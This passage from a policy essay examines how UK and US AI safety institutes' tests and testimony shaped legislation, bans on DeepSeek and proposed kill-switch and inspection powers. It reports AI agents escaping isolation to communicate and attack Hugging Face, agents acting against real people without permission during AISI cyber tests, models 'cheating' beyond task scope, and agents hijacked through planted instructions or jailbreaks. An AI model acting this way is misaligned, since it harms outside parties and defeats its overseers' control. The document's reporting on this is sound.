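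The government also made promises in its written reply to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, ministers agreed that Britain needed AI-specific legislation and said they would shortly consult on binding rules. They also said they would put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers.

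"Statutory footing" can mean two things. Parliament could write the institute into law, which would make it harder for a later minister to close but would give it no power over companies. Or Parliament could require companies to hand over their models for testing. The reply's emphasis on voluntary work suggests that ministers meant the first, though Kyle's remarks about binding agreements suggest the second.

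The consultation was soon late, and in autumn 2025 a witness told a parliamentary committee, in published evidence, of rumours that it had slipped into the new year. The witness also said the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and expected it to do little about systems such as ChatGPT.

### The reasons for delay

Ministers usually answered that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. Under this approach, a financial regulator would check a bank's lending software, but nobody would regulate the company that built the underlying model. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, gave this answer in July 2025 to a written question about statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, and did not say whether it would get any. This is a reasonable argument against a general AI act, but it does little to explain the delay to Labour's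 promised bill, which was about developers.

The Guardian reported other reasons. It said in February 2025 that ministers had held the bill back to stay in step with the Trump administration, and in June that they wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

By January 2026 ministers would no longer discuss the bill's contents. In a Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the minister said she could not "speculate on any further legislation" before a parliamentary announcement, and stressed how uncertain AI's development was over the next five, ten or twenty years. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer whose own earlier bill had proposed a single AI regulator, secured another debate on 4 June about the case for a bill covering all sectors (Parallel Parliament, 2026). When peers asked again six weeks later, the government pointed instead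 to a "regulation for growth" bill meant to help the economy benefit from AI (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

None of these reasons depends on an institute's findings. Ministers had already accepted the case for legislation in principle, so they could delay it without disputing the test results.

Andy Burnham has since replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and has not revived the bill. According to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' commentary, the current session of Parliament began only in May 2026 and the next King's Speech is expected in late 2027 at the earliest. The government could introduce the bill without waiting for that speech, but it has announced no plan to do so.

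### The institute as an argument for waiting

Ministers have sometimes cited the institute to suggest that they are already addressing the risks of AI. In February 2026 an MP on the committee examining the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill proposed an amendment to change the bill's incident-reporting rules to deal with AI. The minister replied that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that singling out AI would give one source of risk undue priority. He added that the government was already working on AI risks, "not least in the AI Security Institute". The MP withdrew the amendment, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*.

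Another parliamentarian asked whether the government would change the same bill because new models had become so good at finding software flaws. The minister began by praising the institute for working with Anthropic on Mythos before the model's release, according to the exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief. The institute's access to companies served as reassurance, regardless of its test results.

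Westminster Brief reports that a minister said the institute's findings would inform existing regulators, during a debate on superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). This is only a claim about future influence. To confirm it, we would need a regulator's guidance or decision that cites an institute result.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Peers had no AI bill to amend, so they turned to the cyber bill. It updates Britain's 2018 network security regulations and extends them to large data centres, companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances, and contractors that run other firms' IT, as a minister explained in a July debate reproduced by Westminster Brief.

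Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer and peer, tabled amendments 12, 85 and 86, which Mondaq describes as linked to statutory powers for the institute. One of them, apparently number 12, appears in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the list of amendments as of 26 August. It would apply to "relevant digital service providers", such as online marketplaces, search engines and cloud companies. Those that relied on an AI product or service in Britain would have to follow guidance from the institute as well as from the Information Commission, which regulates them.

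Under the amendment, a cloud company that uses an AI agent to manage its servers, for example, would have to follow institute guidance when deciding how to protect its network from the agent's mistakes. The institute would remain an adviser. Like California's SB 1047, the amendment refers to guidance that the institute might not yet have written, so it does not count as uptake of the institute's work.

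Other peers went further in the same list. Baroness Kidron wanted to let the institute or the Information Commission apply the rules to a small digital company if its service posed a risk out of proportion to its size. Baroness Harding of Winscombe proposed letting either body demand an interim report after an incident. These would be regulatory powers, which would be hard to reconcile with the founders' statement that the institute is not a regulator.

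Mondaq attributes Tarassenko's amendments to recent accidents. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then checked its own agents and found comparable incidents. The companies and outside investigators discovered these incidents without the institute's tests.

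A written submission published by UK Parliament cites a chart from the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 to support amendments to six sections of the bill, including those on incident reporting. This shows that the research reached people who wanted to change the law, but not that it changed the bill's text.

Tarassenko's amendments had little chance at this stage without government support. A Grand Committee of the Lords does not vote, so a single objection can block a change. Peers usually withdraw contested amendments and may bring them back later. The bill was still in the Lords in late October, and none of the three had become law.

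### The kill switch

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had proposed a more drastic amendment while the bill was in the Commons. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that the amendment, which 11 MPs supported, would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, but could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. Peers later proposed something similar.

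The government rejected it. Mondaq (2026) reports the Cabinet Office's view that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off", since blocking access at home would not stop people from developing or misusing a system elsewhere. This objection is fair for systems that run abroad, as most of the leading models do, but weaker for Sobel's narrower case of a dangerous system running in a British data centre.

### The October pledges and a new clause

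In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised stronger legal protections and better preparation for serious incidents. ITPro reported that the government would look at ways to identify and report incidents and near misses. The government also planned to build on two pilot schemes that had used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in its systems. Narayan asked developers not to release a system whose risks they could not control.

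Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the lack of any new power, timetable or obligation. She also pointed out that even the reporting rules were only under consideration, and that they might apply to operators of essential services that suffered an attack rather than to the companies that built the AI.

Soon afterwards the government went at least somewhat further than the speech. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government tabled an amendment to the cyber bill, meant to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes what is probably the same proposal in much stronger terms, as a clause giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

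If Smith's reading is right and Parliament passes the clause, Polo's complaint about the lack of a new power will be out of date. Her other complaints may remain valid for longer, because the government still has to consult industry and write secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an act. Ministers would probably want the institute to do the testing, because few other officials could. That would give the institute a mandate and something close to the compulsory access that ministers avoided promising in 2025.

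The clause, proposed in October, reversed the government's February position that the bill should not single out AI. The obvious explanation is the accidents that summer. Institute staff may also have advised ministers privately, perhaps about what the accidents meant, but the published reasons for the clause concern the accidents.

### Two committees and a proposed ban

Two parliamentary committees cited the institute's legal weakness in arguing for legislation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights took more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions before publishing *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* in September 2026. It found British law on AI "patchy and confused" and called for an AI bill and a new regulator. In its press release, carried by Wired-Gov as *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee noted that the institute has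 "no statutory power" and that developers deal with it voluntarily.

Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* summarises the committee's proposals, which would put the institute on a statutory footing and require developers of powerful models to submit new ones to it for testing. A separate oversight body would approve high-risk uses in advance and could order systems off the market. Since that body would also test AI systems, Parliament would have to decide how to divide testing between the two. The Information Commissioner's Office was less critical of existing law, telling the committee that the problems AI poses for privacy and data protection were not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

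The government missed its deadline for replying to the committee and made no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee worked much faster. On 13 October it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, four AI companies and the institute (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). It agreed its report, *Guardrails for growth*, four weeks later. In the report's summary, the committee praises the institute's work but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when officials and a company disagree about safety. The summary cites recent escapes by AI agents but no specific institute test.

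The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session and a regulator separate from the institute. According to SCL, this regulator could pause risky training, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the institute would give them technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce their decisions. The committee says that companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know what evidence ministers used to set the limits. If ministers published that evidence, it would be far easier to tell whether an institute finding had shaped a rule. But based on Mondaq's estimate of when the next King's Speech will take place, the bill could not begin before late 2027.

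Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, introduced his own bill in September. It would ban the development and use of artificial superintelligence, defined as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can sideline or disable the human authorities responsible. It would also let ministers monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that might help someone build such a system. Its second reading was due on 13 November. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

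ControlAI, a campaign group, drafted Sobel's bill and had also backed his kill-switch amendment, so its influence on the bill is direct and documented, although the bill may never pass. Institute research was part of the wider debate. Mondaq's account of the bill mentions the institute's work on "cheating", in which models break a task's rules or go beyond its scope, and says such behaviour has added to calls for developers to slow down. This could be conceptual use, but a commentator made the link, and the bill does not give it as a reason.

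| Proposal | Main reason given | What the institute would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Government's promised bill, 2024 | Risks from the most powerful models | A statutory footing |
| Tarassenko's amendment 12 | Attacks by AI agents | Guidance that some digital companies must follow |
| Human rights committee | Gaps in the law, including the institute's lack of powers | A statutory footing and compulsory testing of powerful models |
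| Commons business committee | Accidents, and the limits of voluntary cooperation | A formal advisory role beside a new regulator |
| Sobel's bill | A threat to national security | No new power; ministers would do the monitoring |

### Why Britain still has no statute

Labour promised an AI law early on but did not deliver it, so the absence of a law is unlikely to be because the institute failed to persuade anyone. It is not clear that better test results would have led Labour to deliver one.

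Dependence on the United States is a more plausible explanation. The institute tests American models because American companies let it, and ministers may have feared that the companies would stop cooperating if they faced binding duties. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments while following "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. This dependence is also an argument for a statute, since voluntary access proved fragile that autumn. But a British law might not help much if the American government told companies to withhold their models.

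The institute may also have made it easier to do without a law. Ministers cited it when they resisted AI amendments, as Ritchie's criticism of the case against regulation would suggest. But they gave other reasons in the same answers, and Labour had promised the bill after the institute was set up. The institute probably made delay easier to defend without causing it.

Ordinary politics explains some of the rest. Burnham reorganised the departments responsible for AI. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons worried about continuity in the team behind the cyber bill, whose provisions might not fully apply until 2029. But the government found time to propose 64 amendments to that bill, so a shortage of parliamentary time cannot be the whole explanation.

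The fate of the October clause should help distinguish between these accounts. If fear of losing American cooperation has been the main obstacle, ministers will probably weaken the power over foreign developers or leave it unused. If they pass it and then ask the institute to carry out inspections, the long delay will look more like the result of priorities that the summer's accidents changed.

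## Testimony by institute leaders and what became of it

Institute leaders can also try to influence laws by testifying to legislators. In Britain, committee reports have used their evidence, but it is hard to find a law or government decision that followed from it. The best-documented case is a House of Lords inquiry of 2023 and 2024, which used Ian Hogarth's evidence in several findings about AI. The recommendation most clearly linked to his hearing concerned his own financial interests. A company witness at the same session came closer than Hogarth did to supplying the wording of a recommendation.

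### Who has spoken to Parliament

The table gives examples of British hearings and is not a complete list. It includes ministers and other officials because committees often question them about AI safety.

| Date | Who gave evidence or wrote | Committee | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2023 | Ian Hogarth, chair of the taskforce that became the institute | Lords Communications and Digital | Large language models |
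| 8 November 2023 | Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit, and a senior civil servant | Commons Science, Innovation and Technology | Governance of AI |
| 28 November 2023 | Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, and two officials | Lords Communications and Digital | Large language models |
| 24 February 2025 | Peter Kyle, the technology secretary (letter) | Commons Science, Innovation and Technology | The institute's new name |
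| 25 February 2026 | Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister | Joint Committee on Human Rights | Human rights and AI regulation |
| 8 July 2026 | Narayan and two other ministers | Commons Business and Trade | AI, business and work |
| September 2026 | Henry de Zoete, the institute's director (letter) | Commons Business and Trade | Access to new models |
| 13 October 2026 | The institute, four AI companies and former company employees | Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | AI security risks |

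Some committees dealt with ministers even when the subject was close to the institute's work. Narayan was the only witness at the Joint Committee on Human Rights' session (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026), although the committee later called for the institute to have a statutory footing. After OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits in July 2026, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also sent its questions to Narayan (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). That committee had received Kyle's letter (2025) about the institute's new name ten days after he announced the name at a conference in Munich.

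### Hogarth before the Lords

Hogarth, a technology investor, had led the taskforce for 11 weeks when he appeared before the Lords committee. He testified alongside Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning; Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute; and Ben Brooks, who ran public policy at the AI company Stability AI.

In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Hogarth argued mainly for "state capacity", by which he meant technical expertise inside government. He said that when he arrived at the science department, he found one researcher with a background in machine learning. He said he had since recruited ten people with experience of the most advanced AI, though companies could offer such people ten times the pay.

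He accepted that OpenAI and DeepMind had made earnest attempts to assess the risks of their systems. But he thought the technology was too important to leave companies "marking their own homework", so the taskforce would run its own evaluations. It would start with threats to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and combine its researchers' knowledge with that of security officials.

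Baroness Harding of Winscombe objected that Hogarth's advisory board included no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and that he seemed to be building a team from a single discipline. Hogarth replied that he was addressing the security risks first because they were the most urgent. He also pointed out that the board included a practising family doctor.

### What the committee took from the hearing

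The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard from 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence before publishing *Large language models and generative AI* in February 2024. The report cites Hogarth on several subjects, and some of those citations lead to a recommendation.

Hogarth forecast that the computing power used to build models might grow by up to a million times within a decade. The committee quoted this to support a prediction that models would become larger and more capable. For past growth, it used the government's published figure of 55 million times over ten years instead of Hogarth's 100 million. The committee ended the chapter by urging Britain to prepare for "heightened technological turbulence". It based that advice partly on Hogarth's forecast, but also on about a dozen predictions from other sources.

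The committee also cited Hogarth and the government's chief scientific adviser on the shortage of expertise in the public sector. It agreed that officials needed closer links with industry, but also concluded that officials who depend on a small group of private experts may end up writing rules that suit those experts' companies. Hogarth had not argued this, but Lawrence had warned of it at the same hearing. To reduce this risk, the committee recommended stronger safeguards, such as outside criticism of draft policies and public consultation on proposed technical standards.

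The recommendation most clearly linked to the hearing began with a question from the chair, Baroness Stowell, about how the government was managing Hogarth's investments in AI companies. Hogarth said that he and Sarah Munby, the department's most senior civil servant, had reviewed every investment and agreed which ones he should sell. Stowell suggested that the department publish the details, and Hogarth welcomed the idea. Stowell wrote to Munby ten days later, received a reply in October and wrote again in November.

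In its report, the committee found no suggestion that Hogarth's investments had affected policy, but wanted more openness about senior AI appointments. It recommended that the government describe the steps it was taking to manage conflicts of interest and confirm publicly, within six months of an appointment, that it had completed them. The report cites the hearing and the letters, so their link to the recommendation is well documented. But Hogarth's situation prompted the recommendation, and his technical evidence played no part in it.

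Brooks had a more visible effect on the committee's wording about AI policy itself. He asked the government to make "open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective". The committee quoted him, then recommended that the government "make market competition an explicit policy objective". Brooks represented Stability AI, which releases models that others can download and adapt, so it stood to gain from a policy that favoured open models. The committee dropped the words "open innovation" and added that it did not want the government to back open models at the expense of closed ones. The shared wording and the quotation are still evidence that Brooks influenced the recommendation, but he did so on behalf of a company rather than an institute.

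The committee disagreed with the government's priorities, which Hogarth had defended, and concluded that ministers had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety" and should pay more attention to commercial opportunities and near-term risks. But it also called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk, high-impact models, and said that relying on a few firms' voluntary commitments would be naïve. Hogarth's complaint about companies assessing themselves supports that recommendation, but when peers asked him about the taskforce, the solution he proposed was to hire experts.

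### How the government answered

Before the report came out, Camrose and two officials appeared at the committee's session of 28 November (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). According to the report, members asked him about one of their concerns, what his department was doing to prevent companies from gaining too much influence over regulation. He spoke about removing barriers for smaller companies and did not suggest any new governance measures.

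Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, sent the formal response on 17 April 2024. In her covering letter, Donelan (2024) agreed with the committee that large language models would bring a transformation comparable to the invention of the internet. Her wording was close to the committee's, but this agreement did not commit ministers to any action.

UK Parliament's *Large language models*, the inquiry's official page, lists a letter from Stowell to Donelan on 2 May, the day the government published its response, and a reply two weeks later. Stowell wrote to Munby in October. By then Labour had won the general election, so the ministers who had received the recommendations were no longer in office. The Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, more than nine months after it appeared. Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee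 Report)* (2024) records that Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied for the new government.

The recommendation on mandatory tests did not lead to a law. In November 2026 a Commons committee still listed the absence of mandatory safety assessments among ten weaknesses in British safeguards, according to SCL. The same list includes weak safeguards for models whose release cannot be reversed. The Lords committee had cited Hogarth on a similar point, that open models are harder to recall and fix. The Commons committee may have reached its conclusion independently, since the issue remained relevant and anyone who understands how people copy and share models could see it.

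The inquiry may have had a slower effect through its members. In 2026 Harding, who had questioned Hogarth closely in 2023, proposed an amendment to the cyber bill that would let the institute demand reports after incidents. Following the institute's early work may have convinced her that it could use such a power. But she had long worked on online safety, and the 2026 accidents gave every peer a reason to want better reporting.

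### The institute's letter of September 2026

The Commons Business and Trade Committee had some difficulty getting evidence from the institute. Its inquiry into AI and work opened on 14 April with two academics, one of them Lawrence (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 14 April 2026). The inquiry's final panel, on 8 July, consisted of three ministers (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 8 July 2026). The committee also asked that month to meet the institute.

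The institute took almost two months to answer the committee's request, and offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. In a letter headed *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Liam Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, told de Zoete that the request was "central" to gathering the evidence his committee needed. He asked for a date when Parliament was sitting and copied the letter to Narayan.

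De Zoete also wrote to Byrne that September about access to new models. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the company had left the institute out of such tests. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* quotes de Zoete's explanation that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and that it had "long-standing arrangements" with the main developers.

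De Zoete's letter was useful because ministers had recently given Parliament a more reassuring picture. In June, according to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to two earlier Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release. The letter put on record that such access did not automatically extend to the next model. But MPs could have learned this from the press, because *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) and articles by other journalists had reported Anthropic's decision by 9 September.

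The institute appeared at a hearing on 13 October as part of a new inquiry into AI security, and *Guardrails for growth* followed in November. The report identifies ten weaknesses, including the lack of any statutory power to access models. De Zoete's letter is evidence for this finding, and the institute's witnesses may have provided more. But SCL does not attribute the finding to a particular witness, and the committee had other sources for it. The letter might have made MPs more confident about a fact they already knew.

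The committee went well beyond what de Zoete wrote. He described a refusal and stressed that relations with companies remained good, while the committee treated dependence on companies' goodwill as a reason to legislate.

### What official witnesses leave out

De Zoete could hardly have drawn the committee's conclusion himself. Civil servants who appear before British committees speak on behalf of their ministers, under Cabinet Office guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules. They can supply facts and explain government policy, but they should not reveal their advice to ministers or argue for a different policy. An institute may therefore want new powers even if its director never asks Parliament for them.

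Similar limits probably apply to other institutes inside government departments. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), for example, says that the Australian institute's staff must follow the same requirements as other public servants, including those on security and conflicts of interest.

Officials can be more candid when they speak anonymously. ITPro reports that the Financial Times, citing British government officials, described Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 as a sign of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The passages ITPro quotes from de Zoete's letter contain no such criticism.

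The institute's findings also usually reach ministers before Parliament, if they reach Parliament at all. In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan repeated the government's argument for regulating AI at the point of use, and said the institute's role was to build an evidence base "to inform government decision making", according to Parallel Parliament. An institute might therefore influence a minister without any committee seeing the evidence.

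Private meetings make the effect of testimony even harder to trace. The Lords committee discussed Hogarth's investments with him in public and with Munby in private, and its report says only that members were reassured by how seriously the government took such matters. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* reports that the House committee on China wrote that the American institute had a role in preparing for security risks from Chinese AI. The statement doesn't show whether the House committee's members formed that view from a hearing, a closed briefing or the institute's published evaluations.

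Company witnesses face fewer restrictions than officials on arguing for policies, and committees hear from many of them. The Lords inquiry took evidence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Stability AI, and in October 2026 MPs heard from four AI companies. SCL reports that developers told MPs they would not release unsafe models, but that the evidence also showed companies set different safety thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had met them. A committee can compare the companies' accounts with an institute's, but it will rarely hear an official argue for a new law as openly as Brooks argued for a competition policy.

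Former employees of AI companies gave MPs some of their most critical evidence that October. They questioned the industry's safety culture and described contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from raising concerns. The committee then called for protected channels for whistleblowers, a recommendation that plausibly came from this testimony.

Former institute staff might speak more freely for the same reason, although duties of confidentiality can continue after an official leaves. The nearest example is what two former officials told the Associated Press about the American institute's informal reporting to the White House. They were describing who controlled the institute, which its serving staff would find difficult to discuss at a public hearing.

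## When test results led to government action

A test result can affect policy by persuading officials to change a decision, even if no rule-maker borrows the test's method. The American bans on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, are weaker evidence of this than they look. The US institute found serious weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, but parts of the government had banned the company before those tests, and the reasons officials later published mostly concern Chinese access to data, which is not among the institute's main findings. The British cases are harder to judge, because accidents at AI companies pointed to the same dangers as the British institute's results.

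| Test or report | A main result | Government action that followed | Link to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US institute on DeepSeek, September 2025 | Agents 12 times as likely as American ones to obey a hijacker | Pentagon ban, December 2025 | The legal text does not mention the institute |
| The same report | 94% of malicious requests answered after a common jailbreak | Ban for civilian agencies, summer 2026 | Reported reasons mostly concern data; the supporting evidence is not public |
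| UK institute on Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts completed a simulated network attack | A minister praised the institute's work with Anthropic | A mention of the work |
| UK institute's incident report, August 2026 | Unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs | October pledges and an amendment to the cyber bill | The published reasons are the summer's accidents |

### What the US institute found about DeepSeek

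In January 2025, DeepSeek released a cheap and capable chatbot that challenged assumptions of American dominance, according to AFP's *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by government agencies* (2026). That July, the White House's AI Action Plan directed the US institute to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results.

The institute released its first set on 30 September 2025, summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model did better on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. One American model also matched DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost on average.

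The security results were worse for DeepSeek. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email. An attacker can try to hijack it by planting instructions in something it reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. The same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

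An official could reasonably use these figures to keep a DeepSeek agent away from government email. Lutnick concluded more broadly that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests do not support this for foreign AI in general, because the institute tested only one foreign company's models.

Representative Darin LaHood said he hoped the report would win more bipartisan support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). He already wanted the ban, so this was a symbolic use of the findings.

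### The bans

By March 2025, bureaus of the Commerce Department had told staff not to use DeepSeek on government devices (Reuters, *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*). One email told staff that the ban was meant to keep the department's information systems safe. The institute, which is part of the same department, published its DeepSeek results about six months later, so its tests could not have prompted these bans.

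Congress banned DeepSeek at the Pentagon through the annual defence act, which became law in December 2025, according to Lawfare. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, available in AGORA, gave the Defense Secretary 30 days to order the removal of DeepSeek's AI from the department's systems. It also bars contractors from using that AI on defence contracts. The section mentions neither the institute nor any test result.

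The ban covers anything developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind it, including successors to current models. A future DeepSeek model that resisted every hijacking attempt would still be banned unless the Secretary granted a waiver. The Secretary must also consider issuing guidance against AI from certain other companies. The law identifies these companies by where they are based, who controls them, or whether they appear on certain government lists. Test results could affect this guidance, because the Secretary has to decide which of the companies' systems pose a national security risk.

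The Department of Homeland Security extended the ban to civilian agencies in 2026. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek products and remove any they already have, though they can ask for exceptions. The department did not publish the order until 20 October. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* dates it to 24 July, while CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives 26 June.

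Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin wrote that DeepSeek's models present "multiple threat vectors". CyberScoop reports that his reasons were largely about data. DeepSeek stores it in China, collects personal information from users, and might have to give the Chinese government whatever federal employees type. ExecutiveGov notes that his department also cited research on critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. None of these reasons comes from the institute's main findings.

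The institute's results may still have influenced the decision privately. Mullin acted after reviewing a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council "and affiliated evidence", according to the notice quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). The council's member agencies deal with risks in the government's supply chain. By law, the Commerce Department, including NIST, has a seat on the council, so NIST could easily have passed on the institute's results.

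The scope of the order offers some support for this idea, because it also bans products that other companies develop using DeepSeek's technology. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so an American company can run one on its own servers without sending any data to China. Mullin's worries about data hardly apply to such a product, but any weakness to hijacking would remain. The institute's findings would therefore justify this part of the ban better than his published reasons do. But officials may simply have wanted a rule they could apply without checking how each product used the model.

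Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that parallel orders from the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence give no reasons, so they don't help establish whether test results led to government action.

### Later tests of Chinese models

The US institute, CAISI, kept testing Chinese models, and some results were more favourable to them. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas high cost had been one of DeepSeek's main failings in 2025. It also estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the best American models.

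That estimate comes from a statistical method used in school testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability that a model succeeds at a task depends on the gap between the model's capability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The institute scored models' capability on a scale where every 200 points roughly triple the odds of success at a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so on a task where V4 had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. An estimate like this could inform decisions about chip exports, for example, but it is irrelevant to a ban based on who built a model.

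CAISI also found problems with other Chinese companies' models. In December 2025 it reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. CAISI later found that the safeguards on Z.AI's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those on American models and allowed it to help develop cyberattacks, though the model may resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models.

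CyberScoop notes that Mullin's order names only DeepSeek. If test results had decided which companies to ban, one would expect officials to explain why DeepSeek was worse than its rivals. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek was the best known of them and had worried officials since early 2025. ExecutiveGov reports that in September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Z.AI, of copying American models through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). That accusation concerned how the companies had built their models, not how the models performed in tests.

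### The Mythos evaluation

In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. It found that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Each of those exercises tests a single skill, whereas a real attack combines many. The institute had therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, as The Decoder reported.

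With only ten attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also has no active defenders, and setting off alarms has no consequences for the attacker. The result is therefore a clearer warning for small, poorly protected companies than for a large bank.

A cyber agency or financial regulator could still have acted on the result, perhaps by telling firms to fix known flaws faster or to limit how far an intruder could move through their networks. But a warning about AI-assisted attacks from the Bank of England or the National Cyber Security Centre would show this only if it cited the test, since either body might have relied on Anthropic or its own analysts.

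A minister cited the institute's early work on Mythos as reassurance when Parliament discussed changing the cyber bill, but the test results could equally have supported an argument for a stronger bill.

Later tests strengthened that argument. The Decoder reported that a newer version of Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

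In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed the cyber test The Last Ones once in ten attempts. It averaged 17 steps, well behind the 28.5 averaged by the most capable American models. But Moonshot planned to release K3's weights within days, so governments could no longer assume that a few American companies would control who had these cyber capabilities.

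### The August report on agents under test

On 28 July 2026 the British institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, explains that some agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The testers had given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what the models could do.

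The institute had run the exercise 122 times with several models, and agents acted without permission in 10 runs, or about 8%, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest, both in configurations that are not on sale. The institute asked readers to interpret the incident with caution. The 8% figure comes from a single exercise and combines several models, so it is a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would act without permission.

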